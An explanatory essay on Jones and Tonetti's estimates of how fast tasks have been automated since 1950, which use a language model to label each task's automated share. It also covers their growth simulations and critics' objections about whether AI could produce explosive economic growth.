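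1. The language model lists 100 to 150 tasks that are essential to an industry. People must be able to do each task in principle, and the industry must have needed it in 1950 as well as today. The examples for car-making include assembling engines, fitting windscreens and managing the factory.
2. The model then estimates how automated each task was at ten-year intervals. For cars, the dates run from 1957 to 2017. An answer can be a fraction such as 35 per cent, which allows for tasks that machines do only in part or only at some firms.
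3. Jones and Tonetti average the answers for each date, counting every task equally. The result is β, the automated share.

The instructions tell the AI model to rely on reputable industry sources and ignore economists' growth models. This is sensible, because the AI model might otherwise have presented the theory as data. The car-making instructions also ask it to consider "the fraction of farms" that have automated a task, which must be left over from the agriculture version. This mistake probably did little harm, but it shows that the work is unfinished.

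For private business as a whole, the series has four published values. The last two columns follow from them.

| Year | Automated share (β) | Yearly rise in β since previous date | Automation rate (x) since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | – | – |
| 1975 | 55% | 0.9 points | 1.6% |
| 2000 | 72% | 0.7 points | 1.9% |
| 2023 | 81% | 0.4 points | 1.7% |

The automation rate comes from the tasks left to people, which fell from 67 to 19 per cent of the total in 73 years:

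x = ln(67 / 19) / 73 ≈ 1.7 per cent a year

The natural logarithm, ln, turns the total shrinkage into a steady yearly rate, which Jones and Tonetti round to "around 2%".

The rate hardly changes, even though the yearly rise in β more than halves. Using labour's share of income, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that machines displaced workers nearly 50 per cent faster after 1987, whereas in this series the rate for 1975–2000 is only about a fifth higher than in the preceding period. Some of the steadiness may come from the method. A language model that estimates values for the same task at seven dates, with little evidence about the 1950s, could easily interpolate smoothly between the few facts it has.

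### Retail, cars and computers

The rates for individual industries vary more. Automation was fastest in computers and electronics between 1987 and 2017, at 4.2 per cent of the remaining human tasks a year, followed by software at 3.2 per cent and motor vehicles at 2.4 per cent. Farming averaged 2.0 per cent from 1950 to 2021. Retail was slowest at 1.6 per cent, and its rate fell below 1 per cent in some decades. Software's rate rose substantially over the period, so the steady pace of the whole economy does not hold in every industry.

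Machines now do more than 85 per cent of the tasks in computer manufacturing but only about half of those in retail. This makes 81 per cent look high for private business as a whole, which also includes restaurants, hairdressers and building sites. The language model drew up a separate task list for private business as a whole, so the 81 per cent needn't equal an average of the industry figures. Still, the comparison is a reason to suspect that this list contains too many factory and office tasks.

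In 1950 people did 67 per cent of tasks and earned about 65 per cent of income. In 2023, with 81 per cent of tasks automated, they did the other 19 per cent and earned 58 per cent of income. The average human task therefore went from costing about as much as the average automated task to costing about six times as much. Weak links would produce this pattern, because spending shifts towards essential tasks that improve slowly. The same pattern would appear if the 81 per cent estimate were too high.

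### What a constant rate implies

If x stays constant, the number of years machines need to reach a given automated share is:

years = ln(human share now / human share at the target) / x

Raising the automated share of tasks from 81 to 95 per cent means cutting the human share from 19 to 5 per cent. If the human share falls by 1.7 per cent a year, this takes ln(19/5) / 0.017, or about 79 years. The table compares this rate with the computer industry's and with the 23 per cent a year that a rapid takeoff would need.

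| Automated share | At 1.7% a year | At 4.2% a year | At 23% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38 years | 15 years | 3 years |
| 95% | 79 years | 32 years | 6 years |
| 99% | 173 years | 70 years | 13 years |

At the historical rate, machines take over half of the remaining tasks every 41 years, so the automated share approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it. Even if every industry automated as fast as computer manufacturing has, automating 95 per cent of tasks would take more than thirty years. A rapid takeoff would therefore require faster automation than any of these industries has averaged.

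The arithmetic is correct, but the rate of automation may not stay constant. Like Hanson's theory of slow displacement, the projection fails if many of the remaining tasks depend on a single ability.

Theory doesn't settle the matter either. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which data both improves machines at the tasks they already do and lets them take over new ones. In the version where machines eventually do everything, the human share of tasks ends up following a power law, falling in proportion to some power of the time elapsed. The automation rate therefore keeps declining, and the last tasks take longer than the table suggests. But the early stages, which matter most for a forecast of the next ten or twenty years, can follow many different paths. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, by contrast, the rate rises.

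### Why switching to a machine adds nothing

A farmer who switches to a threshing machine as soon as it matches the cost of hand labour saves nothing at first. If both cost $100 a harvest at that point, and the machine's cost then falls by 5 per cent a year, after ten years the machine costs $60 and he saves $40 a harvest.

How much of the $40 comes from automation depends on the definition. If automation means only the switch to a machine, it contributed nothing, because the whole gain came from better machines, but it contributed everything if it also includes what the machine did afterwards. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth comes from new companies. Apple and Google added almost nothing in their first year, but new companies account for nearly all growth if every company founded since 1900 counts as new.

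There are several defensible estimates of how much past growth is due to automation, depending on the definition. Jones and Tonetti attribute no growth to the act of switching and 87 per cent of TFP growth to everything that followed from automation after 1950. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February seminar, puts the share at "around half". Anyone quoting one of these figures needs to say which definition it uses.

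The zero gain on the day a firm switches to machines depends on machines improving smoothly, but it doesn't require firms to automate one task at a time. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that automating one task changes the payoff from automating the others, so firms may have to automate a whole bundle of tasks together. A firm would still switch when the bundle as a whole broke even, and would gain nothing on that day. But the automated share would then move in jumps, even if technology improved steadily. A series with one reading per decade would hide most of these jumps.

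### Splitting productivity growth into two parts

After setting the switch itself to zero, Jones and Tonetti divide TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × gap

The *baseline* is how fast people get better at their own tasks, plus productivity growth from other sources such as higher-quality products. The *gap* is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. It is multiplied by the capital share because machines do only part of the work.

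A better computer always counts as an improvement in machines, even if a person is using it. When an accountant uses a spreadsheet, the computer does the arithmetic, while the accountant still makes the judgements and is no better at them than before.

Nobody can observe the baseline or the gap directly, so Jones and Tonetti start from the growth of output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, which they can calculate. Automation raises this figure even if no worker improves, because workers can spend more time on each remaining task. If a farm's workers divide 50 hours equally among five tasks, each task gets 10 hours. Once a machine does the threshing, the other four get 12.5 hours each. In the model, cutting the number of human tasks by 1 per cent raises adjusted labour productivity by 1/(1 − σ) per cent, or 1.43 per cent when σ is 0.3.

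For private business from 1950 to 2023, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Adjusted labour productivity grew by 2.3 per cent a year.
2. People lost 1.7 per cent of their tasks a year, so concentration explains 1.43 × 1.7, or about 2.4 points.
3. That leaves a baseline of at most 2.3 − 2.4, or −0.1 per cent a year.
4. TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year, so machines must account for about 1.3 points. They earned 35 per cent of income, and dividing 1.3 by 0.35 gives a gap of at least 3.6 points a year. (Rounded inputs give 3.7.)

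On these figures, people have hardly improved at their tasks since 1950, unless something else was lowering productivity. This is less strange than it sounds, because the official TFP statistics exclude the effect of longer schooling. Jones and Tonetti also guess that today's graduates would not be much better than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices (a laborious calculation in algebra) without a computer.

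As automation advances, labour is concentrated on fewer tasks while machines are spread over more. Measured in the same way as for labour, the productivity of capital fell by 1.0 per cent a year in private business, a pattern first found by the economist Alwyn Young. This fall is hard to explain after seventy years of improvements in machinery unless each dollar's worth of machines was spread over more tasks. Because the result doesn't use the language model's labels, it is the best independent evidence that something like the mechanism in the economic model is real. It isn't conclusive, because capital flowing to the wrong firms could also lower measured productivity. In farming and computers, the productivity of capital rose.

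The calculation also assumes perfect competition, so that income shares reflect how much machines and workers add to output. Rising markups would therefore distort its results, as they could distort those of Acemoglu and Restrepo's method.

### Do the costliest tasks go first?

The "at most" and "at least" in those steps assume that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people keep. If threshing took 20 of the farm's 50 hours instead of 10, a threshing machine would free twice as much labour. The same automation rate would then account for more of the growth in adjusted labour productivity, leaving a lower baseline and a larger gap.

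Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution improved human vision and movement over millions of years but did not select for skill at chess. Tasks that people do badly take a lot of labour, so they should be both expensive and among the first to be automated.

This is plausible for threshing and bookkeeping. But a task can be very hard for people and still use little of the economy's labour, as chess does. Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem by assuming that a task's importance is unrelated to how good people are at it. They suggest that future studies test the assumption that costly tasks are automated first.

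If the tasks that machines took over used only half the average amount of labour, concentration would explain 1.2 points of growth instead of 2.4. The gap would change by the same amount if the language model's estimate of the automation rate were twice the true rate.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimate automation's total contribution with a hypothetical scenario in which no further tasks are automated after 1950. In this scenario, machines and people each keep improving at their own tasks at their historical rates.

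Growth then fades because of the weak links. Machines become very good at a third of the tasks, those tasks become cheap, and spending moves to the other two thirds. The capital share falls almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual 42 per cent. The gap contributes to growth only in proportion to the capital share, so faster-improving machines eventually add almost nothing. TFP growth would have been at least 1.0 percentage point a year lower, out of 1.2, a loss of 87 per cent before rounding.

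The table shows the results for each industry. Comparing them with the results from a halved rate tests how much the findings depend on the language model.

| Sector | Automation rate | Baseline, at most | Gap, at least | Gap if the rate is halved | TFP growth lost by freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | −0.1 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 87% |
| Farming | 2.0% | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 28% |
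| Computers | 4.2% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | −0.5 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 57% |
| Retail | 1.6% | 0.2 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 50% |
| Software | 3.2% | 0.0 | 3.8 | −1.0 | 50% |

Private business loses more than any single industry mainly because Jones and Tonetti freeze its automation in 1950, while they freeze most industries' automation in 1987. They also freeze farming in 1950, but it loses less, partly because its capital share was so high that its result stays above zero even with automation frozen.

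The frozen economy, in which no new tasks are automated, attributes past growth to its sources. It doesn't estimate what would have happened without new automation, because engineers would have directed their efforts elsewhere. The result doesn't favour sceptics of a takeoff either, because if most growth came from automating new tasks, a technology that automated them much faster could raise growth, at least until other limits applied.

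### The result depends on the labels

If the automation rate were half the measured rate, concentration would account for only 1.2 points of the growth in adjusted labour productivity. The baseline would rise to 1.1 per cent a year, nearly all of TFP growth, and the gap would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. This method would then show machines improving hardly any faster than people. In software, the lower bound on the gap would be negative.

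Jones and Tonetti report these figures but do not estimate the growth lost by freezing automation in this case. For a different cautious case, with σ at 0.1 and the full automation rate, they estimate that freezing automation would have eliminated at least 57 per cent of TFP growth.

The measured rate could plausibly be twice the true rate. If machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in 1950, half the measured rate would put them at 64 per cent in 2023 instead of 81. The language model had to judge how far machines have taken over tasks as vague as managing a factory, and a careful historian could plausibly arrive at the lower figure. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to estimate the error. Repetition would show whether the model is consistent, but it would not reveal a bias present in every run. Finding such a bias would require checking a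 sample of tasks against historical records.

### What counts as a task

The task list is fixed, so it excludes new tasks such as repairing a computer or entering data in a spreadsheet. Jones and Tonetti tried a model in which new products bring new tasks, but set it aside because it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

The measure probably makes automation look faster than it was because it leaves out the kind of new work that Autor and colleagues counted. If people did most new tasks at first, including them would show a larger human share of tasks today and a slower fall in that share since 1950. The task list fits worst in computer manufacturing, which hardly existed in 1950 and has the highest measured rate of automation.

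The model's instructions may skew the results in the same direction. They include a warning not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanised, such as painting car bodies, but no similar warning about tasks that people still do.

Equal weighting also makes β depend on how the language model divides work into tasks. In the economic model, a task's importance is already included in how productive people and machines are at it, so a plain average is the right measure of β if tasks come in natural units. Suppose machines do five of ten tasks, so β is 50 per cent. If the language model splits one of the automated tasks into four, machines do eight of thirteen, and β rises to 62 per cent although the work hasn't changed. Patterson's list of a telephone operator's tasks had the same problem.

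These distortions cancel out if the model divides human and automated work equally finely at every date. But an automated process often has well-documented steps that can be listed as separate tasks, while "managing the factory" can stay on the list as a single item.

### An automated share without a language model

In 2024, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu published another series for the automated share. According to Jones and Tonetti, Jones and Liu work backwards from industry data to find the share of tasks automated and the level of machine productivity that would account for the data. Nobody has to label tasks, but Jones and Liu have to assume that automation and better machines are the only sources of productivity growth, and that people never improve at their tasks.

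For manufacturing, they find that machines' productivity at the average automated task has grown little since 1960, whereas Jones and Tonetti find machines improving at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people in every sector they study. The two results rest on different definitions and measurements of machine productivity, so one doesn't refute the other. But the disagreement concerns Jones and Tonetti's central finding, that the gain from automation comes from machines that keep improving.

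Comparing the two automated-share series decade by decade would be an obvious check on the language model, but Jones and Tonetti don't do this. Another possible check comes from Julieta Caunedo and Elisa Keller, who use the price of investment goods relative to other prices to measure how much machines have improved. They have to assume that machines are equally productive at every task, but they don't need task labels.

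### What changed between versions

In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more across sectors. By March, they had lowered their estimate to 3 or more. The table's figures are for private business, except in the third row.

| | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Automation rate | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Smallest gap in any sector | 4.9 points | 3.2 points |
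| Gap | 6.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Gap if the rate is halved | 1.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost by freezing | 134% | 87% |

The measured automation rates are identical. The gap shrank because Jones and Tonetti chose a lower σ, which reduces the multiplier on the automation rate from 2 to 1.43. The January baseline was −0.9 per cent a year, so productivity would have fallen without further automation.

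The January version opens with a warning that the use of ChatGPT is the "key 'weak link'" in the results. The March version omits it, although the lower σ makes the findings more sensitive to the labels. In the January version, halving the rate still left a gap of more than a point and a loss of 45 per cent of TFP growth.

The numbers have probably changed again. Bayesian Investor's July 2026 discussion of the paper gives σ as 0.2 and the automation rate as about 2 per cent. If the other inputs are the same as in March, a σ of 0.2 would put the gap for private business at a little under 3 points.

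### Measuring a break in the trend

Bayesian Investor accepts that the past trend is real but thinks it has ended, because about a decade ago AI crossed a threshold from systems built for a single task to systems whose learning carries over from one task to another. Bayesian Investor adds that the effect would not yet show up in Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023 depending on the sector. This point about the data is correct, so the series can't count as evidence against a break caused by recent AI.

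Extending the series would reveal a large break in the automation rate but not a moderate one. Because only 19 per cent of tasks remain, a small error in β produces a large error in the rate. If the language model mistakenly put the share at 83 per cent instead of 81 in a later year, machines would appear to have taken over more than a tenth of the remaining human tasks. Spread over ten years, that error would add 1.1 percentage points to an annual rate that has averaged 1.7 per cent. But at the pace a rapid takeoff requires, the automated share would rise nine points and pass 90 per cent within three years, which should be visible even in a rough count.

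## What the measured rate implies for future growth

Deriving a limit on growth from an automation rate of 1.7 per cent a year requires a model of how automation affects output. Aghion, Jones and Jones supplied one in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), which Jones and Tonetti later extended. In the model, every task is essential. One unit of labour produces one unit of any task, and one unit of capital can do the same for any automated task.

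### Steady automation and steady growth

Suppose machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The workforce then concentrates on fewer and fewer weak links, which raises output. In the long run:

growth in income per person = x / (1 − σ)

With Jones and Tonetti's rate of 1.7 per cent and a σ of 0.3, the formula gives growth of 2.4 per cent a year, close to actual US growth. But the match depends on σ, since a σ of 0.5 would give 3.4 per cent. If the whole economy automated as fast as computer manufacturing did, growth would be 6 per cent. At the 23 per cent a year that a rapid takeoff would need, the formula gives 33 per cent, but it probably no longer applies at that speed, because it assumes that investment can supply enough machines for all the newly automated tasks.

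In Aghion and colleagues' simulation, the capital share of income starts at zero and levels off at about a third, even though machines end up doing nearly every task. Machine-made goods become so cheap that they never take up more than a third of spending. The few tasks people still do are essential and expensive, so workers earn the other two thirds.

This steady path requires automation to be the only form of technical progress. In a second simulation, technology also improves by 2 per cent a year across the board, and automation proceeds at whatever pace keeps the capital share constant. Growth then speeds up each decade. So even in a model full of weak links, past growth of 2 per cent doesn't imply that growth will stay at that rate.

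### Infinite productivity in one part of the economy

Jones and Tonetti use an extreme case to show how much weak links matter. Machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and the output of every other task stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

On the wheat farm, threshing was a fifth of the work and σ was one half, so the formula gives 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, which is the 25 per cent gain from the infinitely fast thresher.

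The table applies the formula to software, which accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP, and to cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this goes to cognitive work, so s is one third.

| σ | Gain from infinite software (s = 2%) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (s = 33%) | Gain if s = 50% |
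|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti report 18 per cent for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, slightly less than the formula gives. Conversable Economist quotes a calculation from the published version of Jones's essay. In that calculation, AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 per cent, which fits σ = 0.2.

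How these gains compare with a takeoff depends on how quickly they arrive. A 19 per cent gain spread over ten years adds less than 2 percentage points a year to growth. At σ = 0.75, however, output more than triples, which means growth of about 13 per cent a year over ten years, or about 28 per cent a year over five.

The software calculation shows that the country would gain little from unlimited amounts of what software already does. It leaves out the main benefit of better software, which is taking over work that people do now, because that work isn't part of the 2 per cent.

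The formula also assumes that the freed workers stay idle. If the farm's workers spend the hours saved on threshing on the other four tasks, output rises by 56 per cent rather than 25. In cognitive work, if all the displaced office workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 per cent instead of 19. Many would not manage this, so the true figure should lie between the two. The formula's results are therefore not upper limits, but even 48 per cent is a modest gain from infinite productivity in a third of the economy, so the point about weak links still holds.

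### Evidence on σ

Nobody has measured σ directly. Economists have often estimated a related number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is how readily firms use more machines when wages rise relative to the cost of capital. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval, estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young, and a literature review in which Gechert and colleagues argue for an average of 0.3.

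These figures should overstate σ. When wages rise, a firm can rely more on the tasks that machines already do, and it can also hand new tasks to machines. The published estimates include both responses, while σ covers only the first. This is a good reason to think σ is below one, but it leaves a wide range of possible values. Jones and Tonetti test values from 0.1 to 0.5.

Computers' share of income is more intuitive evidence. When the price of computing halves, firms buy more of it, but if computing is a poor replacement for everything else, they buy less than twice as much and their total spending on it falls. In US private business, computers' share of income rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent, even though a chip now has some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit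 Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* makes the same argument from investment, noting that business spending on computer equipment and software peaks at about 4 per cent of GDP.

Firms kept finding new tasks for computers throughout this period, which by itself would have raised computers' share of income. The share fell anyway, so the evidence that σ is below one is stronger than the small decline suggests. But the data come from a December 2024 release and miss most of the boom in AI data centres. If the share rose well above its old peak and stayed there, that would suggest either that computers were taking over new tasks much faster or that σ was higher than economists thought.

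There may also be no single number that describes how firms substitute AI for labour. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the adoption of computer vision, where a firm pays a fixed cost to train a system and then a small cost each time it runs. The model projects that 23 per cent of firms, with 60 per cent of employment, will use the technology by 2035. As adoption spreads, the elasticity between labour and AI falls from above one to below one. This is consistent with a low σ, because the model's elasticity includes firms switching tasks from people to AI. But it suggests that early adoption could look like easy substitution, with bottlenecks appearing later.

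All the estimates of σ come from ordinary changes in wages and prices, so using them to predict what happens when a third of the economy becomes free means extrapolating far beyond the data.

### A loop between automation and ideas

So far the calculations leave out AI's effect on research. Jones and Tonetti add it in a simulation with a loop:

1. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas.
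2. Ideas make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs.
3. Firms hand over a task when a machine can do it as cheaply as a person.
4. Output rises, and part of the increase pays for more research.

Research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so a machine that takes over a task in production takes it over in research too. Working against the loop is the fact that new ideas get harder to find:

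growth rate of ideas = constant × research spending / (stock of ideas)³

Each time the stock of ideas doubles, research spending has to rise eightfold just to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

The March 2026 version runs the loop with two rates of machine improvement. In the scenario "A.I. as a continuation of historical patterns", machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950. In "A.I. as a break with the past", all machines improve 9.5 points a year faster, as in computer manufacturing. People improve by 0.5 per cent a year in both scenarios, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose "via introspection".

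If AI continues the past trend in automation, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income in 2060 is then 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. If all machines improve as fast as computers did, growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and is nearly 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

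The table compares these results with other versions of the same work. The last column shows income in 2040 as a multiple of what steady growth would produce.

| Version | Machines improve as in | σ | Growth in 2040 | Income in 2040 against trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Private business | 0.5 | 1.8% | 1.04 |
| March 2026 | Private business | 0.3 | 2.2% | 1.03 |
| March 2026 | Computers | 0.3 | 9.6% | 2.4 |
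| May 2026 | Private business | Not given | 2.3% | 1.04 |
| May 2026 | Computers | Not given | 13.0% | 3.2 |

The May figures come from Jones's slides for a talk at Stanford, where the fast scenario is labeled "Moore's Law everywhere". The slow scenario hardly changes between versions, while the fast one changes much more. We would expect this because the fast process feeds on itself, so small differences at the start become large ones later.

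The fast scenario's timeline is already out of date. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2 per cent, but the American economy has since grown much more slowly, except during the 2021 rebound from the pandemic. The weak links take about forty years to disappear in this scenario, so if machines everywhere began to improve at the computer industry's pace in 2026, the explosion in growth would come in the mid-2060s.

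The equations produce infinite income, but this is not a literal forecast. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and face a physical limit on their efficiency, set by Carnot's theorem. If production depends on a process that nobody can improve much, that process limits output even when machines do all the work.

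Jones summarises the simulations by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. A criminal with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before the same AI had much effect on GDP.

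### The threshold for an explosion

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly the loop feeds itself. In Jones and Tonetti's model, 1 per cent more output pays for 1 per cent more research, which in the long run raises the stock of ideas by a third of a per cent. Those ideas then raise output per person by some percentage, written Φ:

Φ = 1/3 × (a + (capital share / labour share) × b)

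Here a is the percentage by which people improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1 per cent, and b is the same for machines. The capital share settles at about 0.36 in the model, so the ratio of the shares is about 0.57. People improve by 0.5 per cent in both scenarios. Machines improve by 4.13 per cent in the slow scenario and 9.96 per cent in the fast one:

- If AI continues the past, Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) ≈ 0.95.
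- If all machines improve as computers did, Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 9.96) ≈ 2.06.

When Φ is above one, each round of the loop adds more than the round before, and growth explodes. When it is below one, each round adds less, and growth settles at a constant rate that depends on how fast the population grows:

long-run growth per person = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

With population growth of 1 per cent a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives growth of 19 per cent a year. The scenario that continues past trends therefore leads eventually to near-explosive growth, but the rise is slow, and growth is still only about 3 per cent a year in 2080. If the population stopped growing, the same formula would give zero growth.

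This long-run figure is extremely sensitive to small changes in Φ. Jones and Tonetti provide a shortcut for calculating Φ from the automation rate, with everything in per cent a year:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x / (1 − σ)) / 3

The 3 is the economy's total growth, including population. Applying the shortcut to different inputs gives these results:

| σ | Automation rate | Φ | Long-run growth per person |
|---|---|---|---|
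| 0.3 | 0.85% (half the measured rate) | 0.57 | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 0.88 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.98 | About 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.30 | Explodes |
| 0.3 | 4% (computers) | 2.07 | Explodes |

For the measured rate at σ = 0.3, the shortcut gives a Φ of 0.98 and the full formula gives 0.95. This difference of 0.03 changes long-run growth from 40 per cent to 19 per cent. The January version used nearly the same history but a σ of 0.5. Its Φ was 1.40, and growth exploded even in the scenario that continued past trends. We therefore can't tell from the measured rate of past automation whether growth will eventually explode, because plausible errors in x and σ are enough to move long-run growth from below 2 per cent to infinity.

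The simulations are more informative about the next few decades. Growth stays below 3 per cent until after 2060 in every simulation that extends past trends, whether Φ is 0.95 or 1.40. The weak links slow the feedback loop so much that where it eventually leads makes little difference to growth for a long time.

### Three endings with the same beginning

Long-run growth also depends on whether machines can do the last tasks, and Jones and Tonetti simulate three cases. If machines can eventually do everything, the capital share rises to 100 per cent and growth explodes, after about two centuries according to Markus' Academy. If people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, growth speeds up for a long time but finally falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. The figures for Φ come from the intermediate case, in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never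 reaches it.

If AI continues the past rate of automation, growth follows nearly the same path in all three cases for about 75 years. Even with perfect data, an economist in 2090 could not tell from the growth rate which case would follow. The past seventy years of data, during which people still did at least 19 per cent of tasks, can't be used to tell them apart either.

The last tasks to be automated limit the total gain. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up 95 per cent of costs, output would rise by a factor of 3.6 at σ = 0.3, or 20 at σ = 0.5, and then stop rising. The gain at σ = 0.3 is smaller than what Americans gained from 2 per cent growth over the past century.

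If machines keep taking over tasks at roughly the pace of the past, growth in the model can't reach 20 or 30 per cent within a few decades for any σ that Jones and Tonetti consider. If all machines improve as computers did, growth could reach 10 per cent by 2040, but not 30 per cent. The two scenarios, which Jones and Tonetti describe as extremes, are extremes of the historical record. The model doesn't rule out a third scenario in which machines improve faster than computers did, or in which a single advance lets them do most of the remaining tasks at once.

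### Directed research and digital workers

The January version had no fast scenario. One of Coey's objections is that it assumes new ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportion, while in reality companies have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti could reply that companies have always done this. Firms have been trying to save on their most expensive labour since 1950, so the measured rate of 1.7 per cent already includes the effect of that effort, and the remaining tasks are the ones that proved hard to automate. This reply is fairly strong, but it works only if the incentive stays the same. Bottlenecks take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper, so the reward for automating them grows.

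Coey also objects that the model can't represent AI that improves itself, because it treats ideas about AI like any other ideas. Aghion and colleagues had already considered this case. In their example, AI's ability at cognitive tasks grows without limit, but the effect on output stays modest as long as physical tasks are essential and don't improve. Output explodes only if the superintelligent AI also finds ways to speed up innovation in physical work. Self-improvement alone is therefore not enough for a takeoff in GDP, although such an AI would probably help somewhat with improving machines and materials.

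The objection that AI could change how research works is harder to answer. Jones and Tonetti base their estimate of how hard ideas are to find on past research by people, and Coey expects AI to make it easier to search and combine earlier work. The model's results depend heavily on how hard ideas are to find. If the growth rate of ideas fell with the square of the stock of ideas instead of its cube, the 1/3 in the formula for Φ would become 1/2, and Φ in the slow scenario would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Jones and Tonetti's January version tests a smaller change, a one-time rise of 25 per cent in research productivity. Income in 2040 is then 22 per cent above trend instead of 4 per cent, which adds about a percentage point a year to growth.

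Aghion and colleagues suggest that how far AI could help depends on why ideas are getting harder to find. If the reason is that each scientist has more to learn first, an AI that can absorb the whole literature would remove much of the problem. If the reason is that people have already found the easy ideas, AI would be a better fisherman, but "it would not change what is in the pond". We can't use past data to measure how much each cause contributes, because only people did the research.

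Adding digital workers to the model as a third input alongside capital and labour, as Coey proposes, would change less than it seems to. In Jones and Tonetti's model, software that does a person's task already counts as capital, and firms can already build as much of it as they can afford. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that existing machines can't, which amounts to assuming a higher automation rate. That assumption may be right, but adding a third input doesn't support it.

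Jones uses radiology to show the difference between automating a task and replacing a worker. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because their job involves more than reading scans. Jones thinks wages can rise when 75 per cent of a job's tasks are automated but fall when all of them are, as might happen to Uber drivers with self-driving cars.

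Coey's last objection is that people often work with AI on a task instead of handing it over, which Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out. The omission is consistent with their estimate that people have barely improved at their tasks since 1950, but that estimate depends on the language model's labels. If AI made electricians and nurses 3 per cent better each year at the work only they can do, the economy would keep growing at 3 per cent a year even if machines never took over the last tasks. That growth would raise living standards, but it would be far from a takeoff.

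### Robots by 2030

Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes one input: when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects this by about 2030, and reads Jones's slow scenario as implying the 2040s or later. Once robots can do this work, σ would matter much less, because human labour would no longer be a weak link.

Jones and Tonetti list tasks they think people will do for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. Bayesian Investor argues that AI systems can now learn as generally as people do, so robots mainly need more computing power, more data and ordinary hardware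 engineering. The evidence cited is the rapid rise in the length of tasks AI can complete and research on robot dexterity.

The evidence about task length concerns work on computers, and extending it to physical work is the weakest step in the argument. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which has taken more than twenty years to develop, counting from a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. That example is also imperfect, because roughly the first half of that period came before the general learning methods Bayesian Investor has in mind.

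Bayesian Investor claims that these assumptions would produce growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 if someone put them into Jones's model. A rough calculation suggests that this is nearly right. Once machines do everything, Aghion and colleagues' framework implies that:

growth = rate at which machines improve + (investment share × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 per cent of output, that capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and that 5 per cent of it wears out each year. If machines take over the last task in 2030 and improve by 10 per cent a year, as in the computer scenario, growth starts at 13 per cent, which is 10 from better machines plus 8 from investment (20 ÷ 2.5) minus 5 for wear. By 2040, output per unit of capital has risen about 2.6-fold, and growth is about 26 per cent. If machines improve only as fast as in private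 business, growth is about 7 per cent in 2030 and 11 per cent in 2040.

Full automation by 2030 would therefore break the historical trend in either case, but it would produce explosive growth by 2040 only if machines of every kind also improved about as fast as computers have. The economy would still have to build the robots, which would take years at today's investment rate of 20 per cent. A society that saw such high returns would probably invest far more, which would speed up construction.

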